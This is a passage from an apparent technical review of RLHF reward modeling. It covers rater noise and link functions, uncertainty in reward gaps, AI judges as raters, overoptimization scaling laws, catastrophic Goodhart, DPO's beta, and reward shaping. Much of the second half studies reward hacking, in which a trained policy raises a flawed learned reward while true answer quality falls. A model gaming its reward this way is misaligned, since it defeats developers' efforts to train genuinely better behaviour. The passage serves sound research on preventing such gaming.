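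The intervals for gaps are probably too wide. The paper adds the variances of the two rewards because the answers come from different language models. But both rewards use the same estimated weights, so their errors tend to be positively correlated and partly cancel in the gap. If the correlation were 0.9, the interval in the Bloody Mary example would shrink from about ±1.16 to ±0.37, and many ties would become wins or losses.

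Pessimistic best-of-N also uses the interval, choosing the answer with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimated reward. If one answer has an estimated reward of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.5, and another has 0.8 with a standard error of 0.2, their lower bounds are 0.02 and 0.41, so the method picks the second. The penalty for standard error shrinks as labels accumulate, whereas a penalty for dispersion remains.

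Liu and colleagues generated 128 answers to each of the 805 prompts and graded the chosen ones with another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B. The pessimistic rule raised the average grade from 253.0 to 254.7 when choosing among 20 candidates, and from 244.3 to 249.7 when choosing among all 128. They also tried it with three other selection rules, and it helped in 17 of 20 comparisons overall. The paper gives no standard errors.

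The reward model was a weak guide, because choosing from 128 candidates gave worse answers than choosing from 20. Changing the selection rule also mattered far more than adding pessimism to allow for uncertainty. With 20 candidates, a rule that penalizes unusual answers scored 387.2 without pessimism and 386.0 with it.

### Correcting for how people use a rating scale

Some people rarely give a score below 70, while others use the whole range from 0 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models each person's score as a slope times the learned reward, plus an offset. With only a few ratings, a line fitted to one person is unreliable, so the method pulls it toward the line for the whole population. The weight on the person's own estimate is

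variance between people / (variance between people + sampling variance of the estimate).

If offsets have a variance of 100 across people, and one person's estimated offset has a sampling variance of 100, the method moves that estimate halfway to the population value. With four times as many ratings from that person, the sampling variance falls to 25 and the person's own estimate gets 80% of the weight.

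Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM raters with a seven-billion-parameter reward model. The typical error in predicting a held-out score was 23.3 points, down from 25.5 with one line for everybody, a reduction of 8.6% (95% interval 7.6% to 9.4%). The reduction was 7.6% when Raj predicted each person's later scores from their earlier ones. Predictions got worse for about 28% of raters, and the method needed at least five ratings per person to predict better than the common line.

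Most of the gain comes from correcting offsets, which cancel when one person compares two answers. Correcting offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5%, while correcting slopes alone reduced it by 0.7%. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two answers. The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs improved by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero, so a minority of people account for the improvement.

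The method doesn't work equally well on every dataset. On MultiPref, where people choose among ordered categories, it reduced the error by only 0.5%, although Raj's formula had predicted 18%. When Raj grouped HelpSteer2 scores by prompt instead of by rater, the correction more than doubled the error for two of the four base models trained to predict coherence.

Raj also reports a 12.9-point gain in pair accuracy from relabeling PRISM pairs with the corrected rewards and training a new policy with DPO. The correction is unlikely to have caused this gain, because it preserves nearly everyone's ordering of answers, and relabeling with the uncorrected rewards should therefore give almost the same labels. Replacing people's noisy choices with consistent labels from a reward model may be enough to explain the gain.

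Raj's results are also relevant to the table of rater characteristics from the same dataset. Six personal characteristics explained very little of the variation in slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. This is a reason to collect several labels from each person before inferring reliability from age or education, although slopes and offsets aren't the same as how consistently a person chooses.

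### Rewards as ratings from 1 to 9

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains a reward model to predict a probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 9 for each answer. The probability that one answer beats another is the probability that its rating is strictly higher when the two ratings are drawn independently. An answer's reward is the mean of its distribution. The paper trained these models on 130,000 examples, mostly from public datasets that record one choice per pair. Training the same 32-billion-parameter base model with the Bradley–Terry loss instead lowered benchmark scores by 1.1% to 2.1%. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these differences.

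The spread of the ratings is a poor guide to disagreement among raters. The paper counts it as an advantage that a distribution with two peaks can represent an answer that some people love and others hate, but two peaks can also arise just because the loss gives no credit for ties. Suppose raters are evenly split on which of two answers is better. If both answers have a flat distribution over the nine ratings, each wins 44% of the time and they tie 11% of the time. If one answer always gets a 5 and the other gets a 1 or a 9 with equal probability, each wins 50% of the time. The second pair of distributions fits the labels better, even if every rater found both answers mediocre.

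As in the Gaussian case, extra labels changed the results. The paper marked answers as good, normal or bad, and trained the model to put its probability in the matching third of the scale. On RewardBench, this reduced the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6% to 5.2%. The baseline was the language model before any reward training, whose average difference was 26.7%, so the result doesn't show that the model is better calibrated than a Bradley–Terry model.

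For general data, an AI supplied the quality marks and people made simple corrections. With the 32-billion-parameter model, these marks raised the score on one benchmark of verifiable answers from 66.1% to 67.3%, but lowered RewardBench accuracy from 91.3% to 88.9%. Errors in the marks may explain the drop, according to the paper. In a test on role-play conversations, more detailed marks made by people improved every measure.

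The role-play test also includes a stronger baseline, a Bradley–Terry model trained with a margin between the chosen and rejected answers. After training on mixed data, this model averaged 67.9% over four measures, compared with 66.3% for plain Bradley–Terry, 68.1% for the ordinal model and 70.2% for the ordinal model with quality marks. Changing the form of the reward therefore gained only 0.2 points over the margin baseline, and adding quality marks gained another 2.1.

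### What most preference datasets leave out

A split vote can come from noise or from stable disagreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose another cause, the rater's state, meaning their mood, attention and strain at the time of labeling. Someone who has spent hours reading distressing conversations might start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the effect in preference data. The evidence that rating causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling.

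The table adds such changes to the earlier 70/30 example and shows how often two labels on the same pair would agree. In the last row, everyone prefers the first answer when rested and the second when tired. Raters are tired in 30% of sessions, and one session doesn't affect the next.

| Explanation | Same rater, same session | Same rater, different sessions | Different raters |
|---|---|---|---|
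| Noise on every choice | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Stable disagreement | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Changes in the rater's state | 100% | 58% | 58% |

With one anonymous label per pair, a developer can't tell the three explanations apart. Telling them apart requires repeated labels from the same person, both within a session and across sessions, and the analysis must allow for people remembering what they chose. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, often with a timestamp. They include rater identities less reliably, and usually lack records of workload, breaks or earlier material.

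Adding more raters doesn't remove a bias they share. If 20% of labels come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, overall support for that answer rises by 3 points. For an evenly matched pair, this adds 0.12 to the reward gap fitted by a logistic model. If 95% of raters already preferred the comforting answer, the same 3 points would add 0.95. A small bias in the raters could therefore cause a large error in the reward when they nearly agree.

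If raters who work together make similar choices, their labels give the developer less evidence than labels from the same number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters.

Analysts can still use existing records to look for drift within a session, or for many raters changing at once after new instructions, if the records identify the raters. Otherwise, they can look for jumps over time or on particular topics. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that their hypothesis would be weakened if raters' choices were stable after controlling for topic, model version and instructions. Drift would support it only if it followed raters' exposure to difficult material, since changes in instructions or the mix of prompts could also cause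 drift.

### AI judges as raters

Repeated labels need a different interpretation when the rater is an AI. The DeepSeek judges that supplied threshold labels ran at temperature zero, a setting that makes a language model always choose its most probable output. Such a judge should give nearly the same answer when asked the same question again, so its mistakes are stable biases rather than random noise.

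A judge's accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show whether its errors vary between attempts or recur on the same pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks 86.1% of RewardBench pairs correctly. A majority vote over five attempts would be right about 98% of the time if its errors were independent across attempts, but no more often than a single attempt if it always failed on the same pairs.

The unit of a learned reward usually comes from random error in the labels, so a judge without random error doesn't supply one. The gaps between the rewards of different answers then depend on regularization, early stopping and how hard the judge is to predict, which may be only weakly related to how much better one answer is than another.

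When several AI judges split their votes, the split reflects differences between the judges. In PersonalLLM, a 7–3 vote means that seven of the ten reward models scored one answer higher, and they would do so again if the comparison were repeated. The ten models may also share training data and tendencies. If their votes had a correlation of 0.5, the formula that reduces 1,000 raters to 48 would reduce the ten models to fewer than two independent ones.

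Developers can measure a model judge's consistency more cheaply than a person's by swapping the order of two answers, rewording the instructions, or sampling several verdicts at a higher temperature, and counting how often the choice changes. Repeated human labels on a subset of pairs would show whether the judge's verdicts change most on the same pairs that people disagree on. If they don't, the judge's inconsistency is a poor substitute for human noise in setting the size of a reward gap.

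## Training a policy against the learned reward

Reward gaps start to affect a language model's behavior when a developer trains a policy against them. At first, a higher learned reward usually means better answers. With further training, the answers can get worse while the learned reward keeps rising, which is called overoptimization. Wrong assumptions about rater noise could make this start sooner, but much of the evidence is mathematical, because researchers designed most of the training experiments to answer other questions.

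### Measuring overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against the smaller models by training a policy with PPO or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest learned reward.

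The true reward rose and then fell. Two curves described it well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

- PPO: gain in true reward = d × (a − b × ln d)
- Best of n: gain in true reward = d × (a − b × d)

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline began later. The best-of-n curve, chosen from data with n up to 1,000, predicted the results up to n = 60,000. On the PPO curve, the gain falls back to zero when d reaches e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak, where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

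The simulated rater in this experiment always favored the answer with the higher true reward, so overoptimization doesn't require noisy raters. It can occur simply because the small reward model fails to reproduce the large one. Error-free labels also don't set the scale of the learned reward, so Gao and colleagues rescaled the rewards after the experiments. They thought the scale had probably made no difference to the PPO runs, because most had no KL penalty and the Adam optimizer largely cancels any constant factor in the loss.

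In the runs with a KL penalty, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty worked like early stopping, leaving the policy at an earlier point on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the unit of reward matters mainly because it helps determine where on the curve training ends.

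Methods without a separate reward model overoptimize too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO curve to results from methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, fit about as well as the curve, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that win rates rise and then fall.

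### How far a dataset can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

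v × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where v is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the dataset. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies about 0.7 more divergence, however large the dataset already is.

The same ceiling applies whether the labels are error-free or follow the Bradley–Terry model. The noise scale appears only in a constant factor in the guarantee of how much of the ceiling a good method can reach. Noisy labels may require a much larger dataset before the predicted pattern appears clearly.

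To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In the noisy version, they drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels favored the worse answer. These errors fall mostly on pairs with similar true rewards, unlike errors from flipping labels at a constant rate.

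The best true reward that selection could reach still grew roughly with √(ln M). For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with best-of-n selection, this fit explained 98.9% of the variation without noise and 96.3% with it. For the smallest model with noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better than √(ln M). Each fit had its own intercept and slope, so a good fit shows that the curve kept its shape under noise, but the reward could still have been lower.

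This experiment does not test the effect of a wrong link, because the labels and the loss both used the logistic link. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies; they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt.

### Three routes from rater noise to optimization pressure

**A larger unit weakens a fixed KL penalty.** The ideal policy depends on reward divided by λ, so more consistent raters have the same effect as a lower λ. If the learned rewards of the starting model's answers are normally distributed, d is proportional to the unit of reward. Suppose a developer has set λ to reach the peak of Gao and colleagues' PPO curve, then reuses it with raters who are half as noisy. The unit doubles, d doubles, and the policy keeps only 61% of the peak gain. With raters twice as noisy, it would keep 85%. (The calculation holds the curve fixed, although more consistent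 raters would probably also produce a better reward model and a later peak.)

This effect is derived mathematically, and training runs support it indirectly. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a PPO experiment that raised the KL penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1. The learned reward fell, and an AI judge preferred the policy's answers more often. For the ideal policy, dividing every reward by ten would be equivalent to this increase in the penalty, but the experiment didn't vary the raters. The failed policy trained on majority labels in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* may be another case. A developer who trains to a fixed KL budget avoids the problem.

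**Exaggerating large reward gaps favors the best answers.** If raters' noise is normal but the reward model assumes it is logistic, large reward gaps between answers grow by a bigger factor than small ones, so the policy concentrates on the best answers instead of removing bad ones. This is also a mathematical result. Kallus's simulations of a mismatched link support it, but none of the works cited here demonstrates the effect with human raters.

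When rater noise varies across prompts, the policy changes most on the prompts where raters are most consistent, as in the earlier example of the formatted list and the drug interaction. So far this effect has only been derived, and none of the works cited here isolates it in a simulation or a training run.

### When can wrong noise assumptions make answers worse?

All three routes can waste optimization pressure, but they can't by themselves cause the decline in true reward, at least for the ideal policy. Lowering λ multiplies each answer's probability under that policy by a factor that increases with its learned reward. If the learned reward ranks a prompt's answers correctly, better answers get larger factors, so the average true reward can't fall. This holds for any unit, any bend in the rewards, and any difference in noise between prompts.

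A decline happens only if the reward model ranks some answers wrongly, usually because data is limited or because the model scores some features of answers wrongly. A larger unit or a stretched top end then worsens the decline by pushing the policy harder toward answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Noise that differs between answers can cause the decline by itself. In the earlier three-answer example, answer A has the highest true reward (1, against 0.5 for B and −1 for C), but raters disagree about it so much that the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, with a learned reward of 1.94 against 1.77 for A. The table shows how the optimal policy changes as the KL penalty weakens, assuming all three answers start out equally likely.

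| λ | A | B | C | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.24 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 42% | 50% | 7% | 1.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 39% | 60% | 0.5% | 1.86 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 15% | 85% | 0% | 1.91 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 97% | 0% | 1.93 | 0.52 |

At first, the policy improves by producing C less often, which has the lowest true and learned rewards. After that, it can raise the learned reward only by replacing A with B, which lowers the true reward. This overoptimization happens even with unlimited data and a reward model that can give any reward to any answer, because the model assumes the same noise for all three.

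### Reward errors that a KL penalty doesn't contain

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward. They write the learned reward of an answer as its true value plus an error, and look at how the error is distributed across the starting model's answers. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the chance of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

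If the learned reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward with arbitrarily little divergence. One way is to raise the total probability of answers with a learned reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. These answers then add at least c to the average reward. As t grows, their total probability shrinks and the divergence goes to zero.

For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred increases the average by about 20, at a divergence of 0.08. With a threshold of a million, the same gain takes a divergence of only 0.00015. Lighter tails require much more divergence. For rewards with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 20 requires a divergence of at least 17 if they are exponentially distributed and at least 200 if they are normally distributed.

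If the extreme rewards come from errors and the true values are light-tailed, this policy's answers are hardly better than the starting model's. It still gives ordinary answers nearly all the time, and its high average reward comes from a few answers that the reward model greatly overrates. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

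They also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit, provided that true value is itself light-tailed and has no upper limit.

The first theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think whether it does depends on training dynamics. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal-looking rewards to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. A search for high-reward text found only strings that the chat model would almost never write. Giving the highest-reward string 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

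Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Gao and colleagues had similarly argued that if errors are independent and normal, the true reward should keep rising with the learned reward. In their experiments the true reward fell, so the errors must have violated some assumption. They suspected that reward models learn rules, such as preferring longer answers, that stop working outside the training data. Such errors depend on the answer and can lower the true reward even if their tails are light.

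### Can rater noise become reward error?

The tails in this theorem are those of the reward error across answers, whereas rater noise varies across judgments of the same pair. Even if rater noise is heavy-tailed, unlimited comparisons recover the correct reward gaps, with no reward error, as long as the developer assumes the right link function.

The wrong link function can turn one problem into the other. Suppose raters compare every answer directly with the same typical answer, and the reward model matches their agreement rates exactly. The table gives the learned gaps for two mismatches between assumed and actual noise, with the true gap in units of the raters' noise.

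| True gap | Normal raters, logistic link assumed | Logistic raters, Cauchy link assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 17.7 |
| 6 | 20.7 | 129 |
| 8 | 35.0 | 949 |

In the last column, the learned gap grows exponentially with the true gap, so normally distributed true rewards produce heavy-tailed learned rewards. Suppose a policy gives an answer with a true gap of 10 once in every 700 responses. The learned gap for that answer is about 7,000, so the average learned reward rises by about 10, but the average true reward by only 0.014. If the true rewards have a standard deviation equal to the raters' noise scale, the divergence is less than 0.07.

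Fitting a logistic model to raters whose noise is normal is the more realistic mismatch, and the milder one. The learned gap grows roughly with the square of the true gap, so normally distributed true rewards become learned rewards with an exponential tail. That tail is light, so the policy can't make the trade the theorem describes. But if λ is small enough, the exponential formula for the best policy breaks down, because the rare top answers outweigh all the others. With a finite set of answers, the policy would concentrate on the top few.

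Neither mismatch changes the ranking, so the answers at the top are still the best. A model also couldn't learn the lower rows of the table from real datasets. With normal noise and a true gap of 6, raters would choose the worse answer about once in a billion comparisons, so the learned gap would come from regularization or from sums of smaller gaps instead.

Rater noise also causes reward error through sampling, and this error can change the ranking. Suppose the worse answer wins 2 in 1,000 comparisons on average. A particular batch of 1,000 labels could easily contain one such upset, or four. Going from one upset to four would shrink the logistic reward gap from 6.9 to 5.5, but the Cauchy gap from 318 to 80. A heavy-tailed link therefore makes the largest learned rewards depend heavily on luck, which gives developers worried about catastrophic Goodhart a reason to avoid such links even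 if they describe raters well.

### What β does in a training run

In theory, DPO's β equals λ/s, so a smaller β should let the policy move further from the reference model. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 at a single learning rate and found that divergence instead peaked at an intermediate β of 0.002.

The explanation is in the slope of the loss. For a pair whose log-odds have shifted by Δ in favor of the chosen answer, the loss is −log σ(βΔ), and its slope has size

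β × σ(−βΔ).

At the start of training, Δ is zero and the slope is β/2. Reducing β by a factor of 20 therefore makes the first updates 20 times smaller. In Kruzhilov's runs, the initial gradients were proportional to β to within about 2%.

In Kruzhilov's model, training stalls once the slope falls below a tolerance of about 0.0006. If β is below 0.0012, the slope starts below that tolerance and training stalls from the start. If β is large, the early updates are strong, but the slope vanishes after a smaller shift in the log-odds. The log-odds shift most at an intermediate β of about 0.0028. The tolerance depends on the learning rate, the noise in the gradients and the length of training, not on the raters.

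The parameter β therefore combines the noise scale, the penalty on divergence and the speed of training. The loss doesn't separate them, because it depends only on the product βΔ. Kruzhilov compared two runs on the UltraFeedback dataset, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on a benchmark of chatbot answers differed by about 14 percentage points.

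Dividing the loss by β removes the extra factor from the gradient and leaves the optimum unchanged. With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to raising the learning rate as β falls. AdamW rescales updates automatically, which offsets much of the effect, but the problem returns when β is very small. The experiments used models of at most four billion parameters and trained only a small set of added weights, so the numbers may not apply to larger runs.

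The same factor appears for every link, including Thurstone's, which complicates comparisons of links in DPO. At the start of training, replacing the logistic link with the normal one makes the updates 1.60 times as large for the same β. A researcher who changed the link but kept β and the learning rate fixed would also change the speed of training, and could mistake that for an effect of the noise model.

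### Bounded and normalized rewards

Developers can also change the reward after fitting it. Fu and colleagues compared several ways of doing so, with PPO on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their own method, Preference As Reward (PAR), subtracts the learned reward of a reference answer and applies the logistic function:

PAR reward = σ(r − r_reference).

The result, which lies between 0 and 1, is the probability under the Bradley–Terry model that the new answer beats the reference, averaged over ten reference answers in the main experiments. The table gives each policy's win rate against the starting model after one pass through the data, as judged by DeepSeek-V3 with a correction for length.

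| Reward used in training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Unchanged learned reward | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped at one standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that rewards should be bounded, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. But min–max rescaling does almost as well as PAR, and at any given moment it is linear, so it changes the zero point and unit but not the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't require a curved reward. Standardizing is also linear, but it leaves rewards with a much wider range than 0 to 1. The contrast between these two methods is some of the best training evidence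 that the size of the unit matters. Clipping failed even though it also bounds rewards, perhaps because its limits move up as the policy's rewards rise.

Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's benefit mainly to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward and that learns badly when rewards are very large. Consistent with this, PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. The KL penalty can't explain the benefit because its weight was only 0.005. At that weight, even with rewards confined to the range from 0 to 1, the ideal policy can multiply the odds between two answers by up to e²⁰⁰.

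PAR was also most useful where training on the unchanged reward failed. With that reward, PPO eventually collapsed on a 9B Gemma model and an 8B Llama model, while training with PAR stayed stable. On Qwen3-4B, both rewards worked. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that a developer doesn't need to stop training at exactly the right moment.

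Another advantage of PAR is that it largely undoes the effect of the link. If 99% of raters prefer an answer to the reference, the fitted gap is 4.6 with a logistic link, 2.3 with a normal one and 32 with a Cauchy one. PAR turns all three gaps back into 0.99, provided the developer applies the link that the reward model was fitted with. The predictions for new answers can still differ between links, and noisier raters would still bring the probability closer to one half. Like the reward in IPO, PAR barely distinguishes 99% agreement from 99.99%.

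A hard cap loses more information. Suppose three answers have learned rewards of 4, 6 and 9. A cap of 5 makes the last two equal, so training no longer favors the best answer over the second best. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of capping on two methods that steer a model while it writes, without training it. For one method, capping lowered the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, almost the same as with no steering (2.95). For the other, it raised the average slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29. A smooth curve with a threshold chosen for each prompt gave higher averages for both methods, 3.37 and 3.40.

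The test is somewhat biased against caps because the same reward model guided and graded the answers. A cap is meant to protect against errors at the top of the reward's range, but the test treats the reward as correct. Wang and colleagues also proved that the best reward between 0 and a fixed bound is a step, which gives every answer above a threshold the same maximum reward. They switched to a smooth curve because the step was too sensitive in practice. In theory, then, ties among good answers aren't always a mistake, and the position of the threshold also matters.

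Their results on standardizing agree with Fu and colleagues'. Standardizing sometimes led to a lower reward than no steering. Min–max rescaling gave inconsistent results, probably because of outliers. If five answers have rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 30, it maps the first four to values between 0 and 0.1. A stretched top end in the learned reward would make such outliers more common.

### Margins and penalties in published recipes

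Some developers have tried to put information about the size of a preference back into the reward model. According to Lambert, Meta's Llama 2 used the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m),

where the margin m is larger when the rater's preference is stronger. If a rater scores the two answers 5 and 2, for example, the margin could be 3. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the first answer by 3 points and the other 10% prefer the second by 3 points. The best-fitting gap is then 5.1, compared with 2.2 without the margin. The gap now depends on the rating scale as well as on the raters' noise, and it would change if the developer replaced a five-point scale with a ten-point one.

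Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing smaller improvements from it at larger scale. Lambert says margins never became standard and that most reward models have no regularization beyond the ordinary loss. Most developers reduce ratings to a choice between two answers, which discards the strength of the preference.

The most common safeguard in 2026 is still a KL penalty on the policy's own answers. Some recipes adjust the penalty's weight, λ, during training to keep the divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues trace this practice to 2020 work by Ziegler and others. Like any fixed KL budget, it corrects only for the scale of the reward. Kwa and colleagues expect that when reward error is heavy-tailed, a fixed divergence could still leave the true reward near its starting value.

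### An experiment on the link alone

None of the works cited here measures overoptimization while varying only the assumed link. Kallus comes closest, but varied the simulated raters' link instead of the developer's and compared policies at a single KL budget in each experiment. Gao and colleagues traced the full rise and fall of the true reward, but with error-free labels. Aouad and colleagues added noise but kept the assumed link correct, and Fu and colleagues reshaped the reward after fitting it.

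The missing experiment would be fairly cheap with simulated raters. It would generate one set of labels with normal noise, fit reward models that differ only in their link (normal, logistic or heavy-tailed), and train policies against each to the same series of KL divergences. Matching the divergences would remove the effect of the reward's unit, so any remaining difference in where the true reward peaks would come from the link. The labels should include many pairs in which one answer is much better than the other, since the links barely differ on close pairs. A second set of labels, with more noise on some answers than on others, would test whether the decline in the three-answer example also happens in a trained language model.
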